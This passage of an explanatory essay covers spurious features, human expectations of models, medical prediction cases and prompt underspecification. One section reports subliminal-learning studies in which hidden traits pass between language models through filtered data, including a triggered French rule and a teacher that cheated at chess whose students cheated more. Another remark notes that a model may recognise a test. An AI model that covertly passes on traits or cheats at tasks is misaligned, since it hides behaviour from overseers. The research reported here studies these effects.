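| PathMNIST, ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST, ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

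A developer who tested only on clean images would choose ordinary training for both. Adversarial training did better on damaged images from every collection except PneumoniaMNIST. Mouton and colleagues attribute the difference to non-robust features, though adversarial training may also help against noise and blur in other ways. They didn't test images from other hospitals or networks trained on damaged images.

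### How large a class is to a network

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, whether or not they look like anything. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network gave the class a probability above 90%. They collected many such images and measured how many directions the images varied in, using (Σλ<sub>i</sub>)²/Σλ<sub>i</sub>², where λ<sub>i</sub> is the variance in direction *i*. For CIFAR-10 images, this measure ranges from 1, if all the variation is in one direction, to 3,072, if the images vary equally in every direction.

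The region of images that an ordinary network assigns to a class had about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A region that extends in almost every direction is likely to pass close to any given image, which would explain why a small change can reach the wrong class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust had about 250. In those networks, a few of the classes with the fewest dimensions produced images recognisable as horses, dogs and deer, but nearly all the other images looked like noise.

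CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, gave similar results. At full image size, its regions had more than 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528, both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

The comparison with people is less direct than it appears, because real photographs of cats are only some of the images in which people would see a cat. People still see a cat when slight noise is added to a photograph in any direction. The method also starts from noise that varies in all 3,072 directions, so images that need little adjustment will keep most of that variation. The number of dimensions and the distance to the region therefore partly measure the same thing. The size of a region also can't explain why the changes in the fixed-target experiment contained patterns that helped a new network classify real photographs.

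The changes that fool networks can also slightly affect people's judgments. Salvatore and colleagues write that these changes do not fool people, which is true in the sense that nobody mistakes the cat for a deer. But in psychological experiments, participants who were asked which of two subtly altered photographs looked more like a cat picked the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. The effect is tiny compared with a network's fall in accuracy from 95% to 0%, but it suggests that human vision responds weakly to some of the same patterns.

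### Subliminal learning

In the fixed-target experiment, one network altered the training data and another learned from patterns that people couldn't see. Something similar happens in language models. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

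1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than it did before, although it has seen only numbers.

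Abilities, as well as simple preferences, can pass between models in this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. They removed anything about spelling or counting, then fine-tuned a student model on the remaining answers. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in a modified set-up. A control student, trained on answers from a model without the counting training, scored 26.6%.

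In another experiment, a teacher learned to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of these prompts, and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. A third teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

For the chess results and the main French result, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the lists. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred the French rule using lists alone, but needed 50 times as many.

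The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned their students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a limited correction to them. The effect was strongest when the correction was moderately complex, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question, including the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, not far above the original 8.9%. Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA, so their results don't show whether more complex traits would still appear after full fine-tuning.

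In subliminal learning, as with non-robust features, a model learns something real from data that look meaningless or wrong to people, and filtering the data by visible meaning doesn't remove it. Engstrom and colleagues described their image experiments as "feature distillation", in which a new network comes to use the same features as the old one, and that description also fits subliminal learning fairly well.

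Non-robust features help to predict the labels of real photographs that no network has altered, which probably explains why networks of different designs can all learn them. Lists of numbers have no such connection with cats or wolves outside the models. The connection seems to depend on how a particular model's weights link the two, which differs between models. Cloud and colleagues found that an animal preference didn't transfer between models with different origins. Dubiński and colleagues found the same for counting letters. A student built on a different model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised that model's score to 80.9%, so it could learn the task.

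The two effects also differ in what a developer can learn from an ordinary test. A non-robust feature raises a classifier's score on held-back photographs, so the developer at least sees its benefit. A test on held-back lists of numbers would measure how well the student imitates the teacher's lists, but it would include no questions about animals, so the developer would not notice the student's new preference.

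## Whether the human expectation should prevail

When a model relies on something unexpected, people usually conclude that the model is at fault. The reasoning behind this has three steps:

1. People who know a field know which properties will go on predicting the label.
2. A model that uses those properties holds up better when conditions change.
3. A model that uses other properties is therefore defective, and its developers should correct it.

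This is convincing for cows on grass, but every step runs into trouble in other cases.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a colour word to show that we can't tell from past observations alone which regularities will continue. An object is "grue" if it is green before some time, say the start of 2040, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. The evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules give different predictions for emeralds in 2041. Hardly anyone would expect blue ones, and Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is to explain why not.

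In machine-learning terms, both rules have zero training loss. A test set from the same distribution can't distinguish them either, because the held-out emeralds also date from before 2040. Nakkiran's objection to the definition of non-robust features uses the same construction.

Goodman called predicates "projectible" if we can extend them to new cases, as we can with "green". Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that this only names the solution. Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is defective. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which means blue before 2040 and green afterwards, "green" is the word that needs a date, since it means grue before 2040 and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only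 because it is entrenched in our habits of classification, which might be a historical accident.

W. V. Quine, another philosopher, answered in 1969 that evolution shaped those habits. Our ancestors survived partly because they noticed useful properties, so we have some reason to trust the similarities that strike us as natural. This doesn't fully solve the riddle, because an ancestor who tracked grue would have picked the same fruit, since 2040 had not arrived. Natural selection also could not have adapted our sense of similarity to chest X-rays. Quine expected mature sciences to replace that inborn sense with the predicates of their best-confirmed theories.

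People's expectations about which predictors will be stable summarise evidence from outside the data set, and deserve about as much trust as that evidence does. A radiologist who distrusts a metal token in an X-ray as a predictor knows that technicians put it there and that technicians elsewhere may do it differently. People who aren't surprised by a cow on a beach have seen cows in more places than the training photographs show. If people don't use such expectations to choose between rules that fit the past data equally well, the training procedure's inductive bias will determine which rule the model uses.

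### Real patterns and artifacts

Non-robust features make the riddle a practical problem because they are predictive, but neither entrenchment nor evolution gives us a reason to rely on them. Buckner asks which of them are real properties of the world that only an "alien" perception can detect, and which are artifacts of how networks process images.

Many birds have four kinds of colour-detecting cell and see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people. A lens flare is an artifact that the camera creates out of bright light, but it still helps to predict where the sun is. Predictive success therefore can't show whether a network has found a real feature or an artifact. The danger is in misreading an artifact, for example by taking the flare for an object in the sky.

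One way to distinguish artifacts from real features is to vary the network's design, settings and learning method, as well as the camera, while keeping the subject the same, and check whether the same feature keeps turning up. For example, changing the lens changes the flare in a photograph of a bird but not the bird's plumage. Experiments by Ilyas, Li and their colleagues had mixed results, with non-robust features carrying over between network designs but much less between learning methods. Even a feature that recurs across networks could be an artifact, because networks may share a bias towards simple features. Until researchers know which design choices produce which artifacts, they can't be sure that they have varied the right ones.

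People who understand an artifact may be able to use it. A passing train's horn seems to drop in pitch although the horn itself doesn't change, and someone who knows why can calculate the train's speed from the drop.

In some fields, human expectations have a poor record. Buckner gives the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind network that predicts how proteins fold. In its first entry in the field's regular competition, it was 15% more accurate than scientists who had spent their careers on the problem. If its success depends on patterns that nobody can grasp, which is speculation, restricting it to familiar features would have made it worse. Buckner also asks whether such predictions would count as scientific progress if they left people understanding no more than before. That concern is separate from instability, since a feature can be stable without anyone understanding it.

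### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum. But another program, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die.

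Doctors consider asthma a serious risk for someone with pneumonia. The rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death was still true of the data, because patients with asthma usually went straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose that 95% of patients with asthma get intensive care and 5% of these die, while the other 5% stay at home and 25% of these die. The records then give

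P(death | asthma) = 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 6%.

If 11% of the other patients die, a model is right to rank asthmatic patients as lower-risk. But someone deciding whom to send home needs to know P(death | asthma, sent home), which is 25%. A hospital that followed the model would take away the care that had made its prediction true. Using the model is enough to cause this distribution shift, even at the same hospital with the same kinds of patients. Testing the model on held-out patients wouldn't reveal the problem, because doctors treated them the same way as the patients in the training data.

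The researchers used logistic regression instead of the neural networks. It had learned the same pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could have corrected the networks for asthma too, but they worried that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody knew about, perhaps for pregnant women. Later work supports this worry. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer, more transparent model to 14,199 patients from the project, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients also got care earlier and got more of it.

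The explanation is less certain than most retellings suggest. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the doctors said the rule was probably a true pattern. They thought asthmatic patients had probably noticed their breathing trouble sooner and gone straight to hospital. This was the doctors' informed judgement, not a measured effect of intensive care.

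The doctors' own expectation is also hard to check, because hospitals rarely withhold treatment from asthmatic patients to study the outcome. Research on COVID-19 has the same difficulty. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* combines Spanish studies and reports that the odds of death were 22% lower for patients with asthma (95% confidence interval 12% to 31%). *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* combines seven studies from three continents, with 10,136 patients, and finds no clear difference. These results concern another disease and don't separate the effect of asthma from the effect of care. They don't show that asthma is harmless without treatment, but they make it less surprising that a model would find asthmatic patients at no greater risk.

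A model that includes the asthma pattern can be dangerous for triage but right for an insurer. Caruana points out that an insurance company has to set money aside for patients, so it wants to know how many will survive under the care they actually get. Including the asthma pattern makes that forecast more accurate.

### Race in medical images

The doctors could read the asthma rule and had a good idea of what caused it, but nobody could say what feature the networks were using in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained these networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists can't do by looking. On chest X-rays, the networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, even at hospitals that had supplied no training images. Body-mass index gave an AUC of only 0.55 and recorded diseases 0.61,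 so neither explains the result. The networks also kept much of their ability when the researchers filtered out fine detail or broad outlines.

The expectation that a chest X-ray doesn't reveal a patient's race was wrong. But people also believe that race should not affect a diagnosis, and measuring accuracy can't refute that belief, because it is a judgement about harm. Suppose doctors have missed a disease more often in Black patients, so the recorded labels understate how common it is among them. A network that detects race could repeat the doctors' errors and score better against those labels as a result.

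These results don't show that diagnostic networks rely on race. Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to identify race, and a network trained to detect pneumonia could contain the same information without using it. To find out, someone would have to change the racial signal in an image without changing the signs of disease, which is difficult when nobody knows what the signal is. A radiologist checking the network's answers would not notice if it relied on race. In the asthma case, the doctors' knowledge was enough to expose the problem. Here, people know the model should ignore race, but they need other methods to check whether it does.

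### Causal features in new places

The second step in the argument is that a model holds up better if it uses the properties people expect to be stable. Many researchers expect causes to be stable. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set was a table of features, divided into groups called domains. Nastl and Hardt trained models on some domains and tested them on others.

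The researchers sorted the features by their relation to the label, with help from published research and a medical practitioner. For diabetes, where the domains were racial groups, they classed sex, education, marital status and past smoking as causal. A wider "arguably causal" set added obesity, exercise and other features that may influence diabetes but may also result from it. They called effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure, anti-causal. They then trained about 42,000 models, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed for shifting data.

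On all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy in new domains, or tied for it within the margin of error. The arguably causal features did at least as well as the strictly causal ones on every task. Accuracy also dropped significantly less with all the features on seven tasks. It dropped less with causal features on only one task, hospital mortality, where the models predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone.

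Adding effects of the label to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains on all five tasks. This was surprising because, used alone, these effects predicted no better than a constant guess in familiar domains and did extremely badly in new domains on two of the tasks.

This is partly unsurprising because the causal models had so few features. To predict the length of a stay in intensive care, they used 5 of the 7,491 available. Accuracy also distinguishes models poorly when one answer is much more common. On the diabetes task, a rule that gave everybody the same answer came within about one percentage point of the best model. However, Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusions with balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight. They also tried 500 random sets of features per task, and almost none beat the full set. The exceptions all came from the task of predicting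 whether a student would answer a question correctly. Models did better on that task without the feature for the skill being tested, even though that skill is one of the most obvious causes in the study.

None of this contradicts the theory, which says that a causal rule has the smallest *worst-case* error if the features may change in any way, provided that the table includes every direct cause and those causes keep affecting the label in the same way. If the changes are mild, a causal rule may have a larger error than a rule that also uses other features. Nastl and Hardt doubt that the conditions often hold in tables like theirs. They note that smaller classes improved teaching much less in California than in Tennessee.

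Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the supposedly causal features were not stable in these data. In the income task, for example, the relation between the label and a person's race or place of birth varied a lot between domains. Many of the non-causal features hardly varied. A model with all the features therefore had more stable information.

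They illustrate this with simulated data, which a simplified version can explain. Let

*y* = *x* + *s*·*r* + noise,

where *x*, *r* and the noise are independent and have variance 1. The relation between *x* and *y* is fixed, but *s* may change. If *s* = 1 in training, a model with both features learns to predict *x* + *r*, and its average squared error in use is 1 + (*s* − 1)². A model that uses only *x* has an error of 1 + *s*².

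| *s* in use | Error with both features | Error with *x* alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The unstable feature has to lose more than half its strength before a model does better without it. Machlanski and colleagues tested the first and last of these situations and found the same pattern.

Machlanski and colleagues defend the theory, but their reply weakens the claim that people know which properties are stable. Nastl and Hardt consulted the research literature and still chose causes whose relation to the label shifted. Machlanski and colleagues think that Nastl and Hardt may have misjudged some causes, or that unrecorded factors interfered with others. A developer with a similar table of data would face the same difficulties.

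Developers often have a few labelled examples from the setting where they will use the model, and these can help. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) analysed this case for linear regression in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* The developer has plenty of data from the old setting, *n* labelled examples from the new one, and a list of *M* sets of features that might be invariant. In a toy skin-cancer example, one set contains only causes of the disease, and another adds a symptom that might not look the same in the old and new groups of patients.

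Whether a developer can identify the best set of predictors depends on the margin Δ, the difference in error between that set and its rivals in the new setting. If Δ is larger than roughly log(*M*)/*n*, where *M* is the number of candidate sets and *n* is the number of new examples, the developer can reliably do about as well as the best set, as long as the old data are plentiful and the inputs haven't changed too much. If Δ is smaller, no method can reliably identify the best set. Ignoring constant factors, 100 new examples are enough to detect a margin of around 0.01 between two sets. Simple cross-validation, which compares scores on the new examples, may need a margin closer to 0.1.

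Kostin and colleagues also show that large shifts produce large margins in linear causal models. Incomplete knowledge of the causes is therefore most useful when a lot changes. This fits the results on ordinary tables, where the features that mattered seem to have changed little, and the asthma case, where sending patients home would change their care completely. Nastl and Hardt name pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a problem where causal methods may help.

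### Why "problems" is a good sign

Some departures from expectation are not defects, although the last step in the argument treats them all as defects. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied such departures in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* They trained simple classifiers to tell one-star from five-star Amazon reviews by their words. "Problems" counts in favour of a good review and "fit" counts in favour of a bad one. Both make sense, because happy customers write "no problems" and people seldom mention whether a car part fits unless it doesn't. "Minutes" predicts a good review for car products, which may take five minutes to install, and a bad review for pet products, which may last only five minutes.

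Qu and colleagues asked 300 people about such words. The chosen words looked neutral or misleading, but the classifiers were significantly less accurate on new reviews without them. Participants said whether each word suggested a good or bad review, gave examples of how reviewers might use it, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. A group given no help got the direction right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It both got the direction right and accepted the word as strong evidence in only 25% of cases.

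The other groups saw a pie chart of how many good and bad reviews contained the word, a sample of 50 such reviews, typical phrases containing the word, or a combination of these. The table shows where they did significantly better than the group without help.

| Shown to participants | Right direction | Right direction, and accepted as evidence | Valid examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | Better | Better | No clear difference |
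| Reviews | No clear difference | Better | Better |
| Phrases | Better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.056) | Better |
| Reviews and pie chart | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| Phrases and pie chart | Better | Better | Better |

The pie chart changed people's answers but didn't help them see why the answers were right, and they found it no more understandable or trustworthy than no help. Showing phrases with the chart also changed their answers, and it helped them explain the words. None of these aids made people more confident.

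"Right" in this study means agreeing with the classifier, so a person could do well by deferring to the chart. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept a model without understanding it. The test reviews also came from the same source as the training reviews, so the study doesn't show that "problems" would be as useful in another shop. The word is also only a crude substitute for the phrase, because a classifier that counts single words will count "problems with the battery" somewhat in a review's favor, while one that uses phrases doesn't have to. Still, the participants' first reaction was wrong about how people write reviews, and removing the word to satisfy them would have made the classifier worse.

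People's intuitions are fallible, but people need them to catch a model's mistakes. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue formally that an explanation can show people how a model decides, but can't show them that the model is wrong unless they bring some knowledge of the task. Someone who knew nothing about asthma would have concluded from the pneumonia rule that asthma lowers the risk. In the paper's experiments, participants agreed with the model more often when the researchers had removed any chance to use intuition, and also when the explanation matched their intuitions.

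*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller study, in which 26 people thought aloud while they used an AI system to guess incomes and classify biographies. Participants overruled the system when they felt sure of a different answer, when its explanation gave weight to a feature that they thought shouldn't count, or when they thought AI handles that kind of case badly. Showing them the weight of each feature didn't improve their decisions and made them follow more of the system's mistakes. Showing them two similar past cases, with the system's answers and the true ones, helped them do better than either the system or people alone. Most participants had experience with machine learning, so other users may react differently. But as in the "problems" study, people judged unfamiliar evidence better when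 they could see concrete cases.

### Accuracy and human-likeness in vision

Image classifiers do not necessarily come to use the features people use as they improve, even though training them to do so can make them more accurate. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks with records of which parts of a picture people rely on to recognise an object. Among the best networks, the more accurate ones relied on less human-like features. Networks trained to match the human records, however, became both more accurate and more human-like.

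On another measure, a newer network comes much closer to people. Researchers show a network an image with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and note which object it names. People choose the shape about 96% of the time, while most earlier networks did so only 20–30% of the time. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported 87% for a very large network from Google. A network can therefore become more human-like in preferring shape to texture and still rely on different parts of an image from those people use.

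Even errors that seem alien may be partly intelligible to people. Buckner describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people saw images made to fool networks, many of them meaningless patterns, and guessed what label a computer would give. Their guesses were much better than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks capture what things look like to people but can't distinguish this from what things are.

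These comparisons measure resemblance to people and give little evidence about which features will remain reliable. A network that uses a cow's hooves where people look at the head may be using an equally stable feature.

### What a mismatch counts against

A mismatch counts against the model when someone can name a likely change, in the setting where people will use the model, that would break the relation between the feature and the outcome. In the asthma case, the change is the decision to send patients home. For the pneumonia network that used the hospital's identity, it is a move to a new hospital. Surprise alone is weaker evidence, because people can be surprised by a feature without being able to name such a change. An objection based on harm doesn't require predicting a change.

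If a feature's relation to the outcome holds under the conditions that the model will meet, the human expectation probably needs correcting. For example, someone who trusts only causes would not use high blood pressure to predict diabetes, because it is an effect of the disease, but effects like this improved predictions in new domains. An explanation of why the relation holds strengthens the case for using the feature, because it suggests when the relation might fail. If the word "problems" indicates a positive review because reviewers write "no problems", it will stop doing so if they stop using that phrase. Without an explanation, the only evidence for a feature is its test results, which cover only the conditions that someone thought to test.

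Sometimes neither the person nor the model is wrong, because they describe different situations. A doctor who says that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous is thinking of a patient without special care, whereas the model's prediction reflects patients who received it. In other cases, such as many non-robust features, nobody yet knows whether the pattern is real, and the mismatch is a reason to investigate. Until that is settled, what to do depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A shop can use the word "problems" to help sort its reviews, but a hospital should not send asthmatic patients home while it waits for more evidence.

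## Why examples and a score do not specify a task

Even when a model should follow a human expectation, it will do so only if the training or the instructions convey that expectation. People who set a prediction task usually supply labelled examples and a loss to minimise, but these define only part of the task.

### Four rules that fit the same photographs

Suppose photographs differ only in whether the animal is shaped like a cow or a camel and whether it stands on grass or sand, which makes four kinds of photograph. A rule gives each kind the label "cow" or "camel", so there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible rules. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, the examples give labels for only two of the four kinds, so four of the 16 rules fit them perfectly.

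| Rule | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | "cow" | "camel" |
| Follow the ground | "camel" | "cow" |
| Answer "cow" only if both cues indicate a cow | "camel" | "camel" |
| Answer "cow" if either cue indicates a cow | "cow" | "cow" |

All four rules have the lowest possible loss, and a same-distribution test can't separate them. Someone who wants to recognise cows wants only the rule that follows the shape, because they believe the ground under an animal shouldn't affect its label. If we add the condition that changing the ground must never change the answer, the other three rules fail it.

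With *k* two-valued properties that all match the label in training, there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> kinds of photograph. The examples show the label for only two of them, so 2<sup>(2<sup>*k*</sup> − 2)</sup> rules fit the examples. That is 64 rules for three properties and about a billion for five. With three properties, expecting one to be irrelevant cuts the 64 rules to 4, and expecting a second to be irrelevant cuts them to 1.

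Let *A* be the set of predictors that do about as well as possible on the data, and *W* the set that the person setting the task would accept. Successful training returns some member of *A*. If all of *A* lies inside *W*, the data and the loss specify the task well enough. If only part of *A* does, the task is underspecified, and the result may depend on the random seed or the inductive bias. If none of *A* does, there is a structural conflict, and the better the training works, the more certainly it returns something the person rejects. *W* depends on that person's expectations about the domain, which neither the data nor the loss contains, so those expectations are part of the task even if nobody wrote them down.

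A person who would call "camel" a mistake for a cow on a beach wants more from a model than a good test score. Examples and a score specify the whole task only if the task is defined as scoring well on the test set. Some competitions define it this way, and their organisers have no grounds to object if the winning model uses the grass to recognise cows.

### Would more varied data settle it?

In the toy example, two more photographs are enough to single out the shape rule. A cow on sand, labelled "cow", leaves only the shape rule and the rule that accepts either cue. A camel on grass, labelled "camel", then eliminates the either-cue rule. So varied data narrow the choice, and collecting them is often a good remedy.

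But someone has to choose what to vary. A photographer who expected fences to cause trouble might photograph cows with and without fences, all of them on grass, and the ground would be as good a cue as before. Varying everything is impractical, since 20 two-valued properties have more than a million combinations. A model doesn't need an example of each one, because its inductive bias lets it generalize to combinations it hasn't seen, but its answers for those then depend on the bias rather than the data.

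Collecting data from many sources without a plan can correct misleading patterns that differ between the sources, but not ones they share. For example, if hospitals everywhere rush asthmatic patients with pneumonia into intensive care, records from more hospitals will still show that asthma goes with a lower risk of death. The records would lack asthmatic patients whom doctors sent home, and only someone who already suspected a problem would know to look for them.

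### Expectations as contracts

An expectation is easier to check once someone has stated it. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues borrow the idea of a contract from philosophical work on trust between people in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They describe trusting a model as believing that it will keep to a particular contract, and they say any discussion of that trust should make the contract explicit.

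The common phrase "trust that the model is correct" doesn't specify which cases the trust covers. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation shows that it is usually right about certain groups of applicants, a loan officer can reasonably trust it for those groups. The model's overall accuracy hasn't changed, but the officer now has a narrower contract, which covers correctness only for those applicants.

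Jacovi and colleagues also treat the context as part of the contract. A medical model may work well on samples like those in its training set but badly on samples with rare features. The pneumonia models of the 1990s could satisfy a contract about deaths under the usual care but not one about patients sent home. Different contracts also need different evidence, such as adversarial attacks for a claim about security and checks on the data for a claim about privacy.

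Here, a contract should also be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show it to be wrong. "The network recognises pneumonia" is too vague to test, but "within each hospital, the network ranks patients with an AUC of at least 0.8" is specific enough. The network of Zech and colleagues would have met this second contract at Mount Sinai and failed it at NIH, which its developers could have found out without any X-rays from Indiana.

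*Trust in AI* (2022) frames this as estimating, from evidence about a model's behaviour, how likely the model is to keep a given contract. People would then use this estimate and the possible consequences of failure to decide how closely to supervise the model. The paper argues that interacting with the model as a black box is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that understanding its internals is neither. That is plausible for a cow classifier, because a tester can change the background and see whether the answer changes, but it is more doubtful for a model that can recognise a test.

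### Why nobody mentions the beach

People rarely state their expectations in advance, partly because there are too many to list and partly because other people don't need to be told. A cow's label shouldn't depend on the ground, the season, the height of the tripod, the make of the camera, and so on. A farmer who asks a helper to count the cows doesn't add that a cow on a beach still counts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that research on communication treats this kind of omission as a common feature of human language.

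Ordinary testing doesn't make people notice these expectations because, when the cows in the test photos stand on grass, a model that relies on the grass still gives the right answers. When the model fails on a cow on a beach, people notice one of their many unstated expectations, that it should go by the animal's shape. Similarly, doctors had no reason to tell a computer program that asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients until they read a learned rule implying that asthma lowered their risk.

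*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi et al., 2025) describes the same pattern among developers who build products on language models. A developer writes a short prompt, looks at some outputs, and adds an instruction after noticing a problem. This method tends to miss three kinds of requirement: those that apply only in some cases, such as mentioning visas for trips abroad; serious ones that models seldom violate, such as never suggesting a dangerous activity; and those that are hard to check by eye, such as keeping the suggested sights close together.

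### What language models fill in

Developers may not need to state these expectations. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of text by people who know that travellers need visas and that cows can stand on beaches, so it may have already learned them.

To find out how far this is true for prompts, Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They took some from published prompts, had GPT-4o propose others, and kept only those that at least one of three human judges considered important. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. The researchers then measured how often three models (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and o3-mini) satisfied each requirement, and counted an omitted requirement as guessed if a model satisfied it at least 98% of the time.

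| Omitted requirements | Guessed |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| About format, such as starting with a summary | 70.7% |
| Found in developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Conditional, such as warning about the weather | 22.9% |

The models met many requirements without being told to, but these were mostly universal ones. Developers often specified things that the models would have done anyway and tended to overlook conditional requirements, which the models also missed. If a prompt omits five requirements and a model has an independent 41% chance of meeting each, it will meet all five only about 1% of the time.

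The guesses were also unstable. A model's success with an omitted requirement varied more than twice as much between prompts as its success with a stated one. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same model, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of omitted requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between two 2024 versions of GPT-4o, for example, the chance of getting skimmable text fell by 48% when the prompt didn't ask for it. Like image classifiers trained with different seeds, the two versions could behave alike where developers had specified the behavior and differently elsewhere.

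Stating every requirement didn't work well either. The models followed 98.7% of the requirements when each was the only one in its prompt. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o followed 85.0% and Llama 79.7%. Yang and colleagues got better results from a program that searched for the best subset to state. It raised average accuracy by 3.8% and made the prompts more than 40% shorter, because it could drop requirements that the model met by default. But someone still had to think of all the requirements, because the program needed the full list to measure its progress.

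These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably handle long instructions better, but that helps only with stated requirements. Some of the omitted requirements were matters of taste, since two of the three judges could have thought them unimportant. A better model might still not guess them, because developers want different things.

### What one answer suggests about the next

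People also have expectations about the model itself. When they see it solve a hard problem, they assume it can solve an easier one, as a person could. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these inferences and showed that a model can be better at every question and still serve its users worse.

In one example, a model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Users correctly conclude that the first model is only good for arithmetic, so they ask it only arithmetic questions and it always answers correctly. They conclude that the second is good at mathematics in general and ask it all three kinds of question. If they ask each kind equally often, it is right only two-thirds of the time.

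To measure the inferences people make, Vafa and colleagues asked them how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's mind, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that might. A small language model trained on the results predicted fairly well which pairs would change people's beliefs, with an AUC of 0.81. According to its predictions, a wrong answer changes people's beliefs more often than a right one.

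Some of the inferences failed in ways that would surprise most teachers. Llama-2-70B solved a problem about saving and spending but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It correctly answered a question about which footballer was playing where, then failed on an almost identical one. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two short stories described something clearly wrong.

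Vafa and colleagues then used their predictor to estimate what people would believe about eight language models, and scored those beliefs against the models' actual answers. For one question, the score is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, *b* is the person's confidence that it will, and α is the importance of avoiding wrong answers. A person with these priorities should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The researchers rescaled the average so that 1 is a perfect score.

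| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

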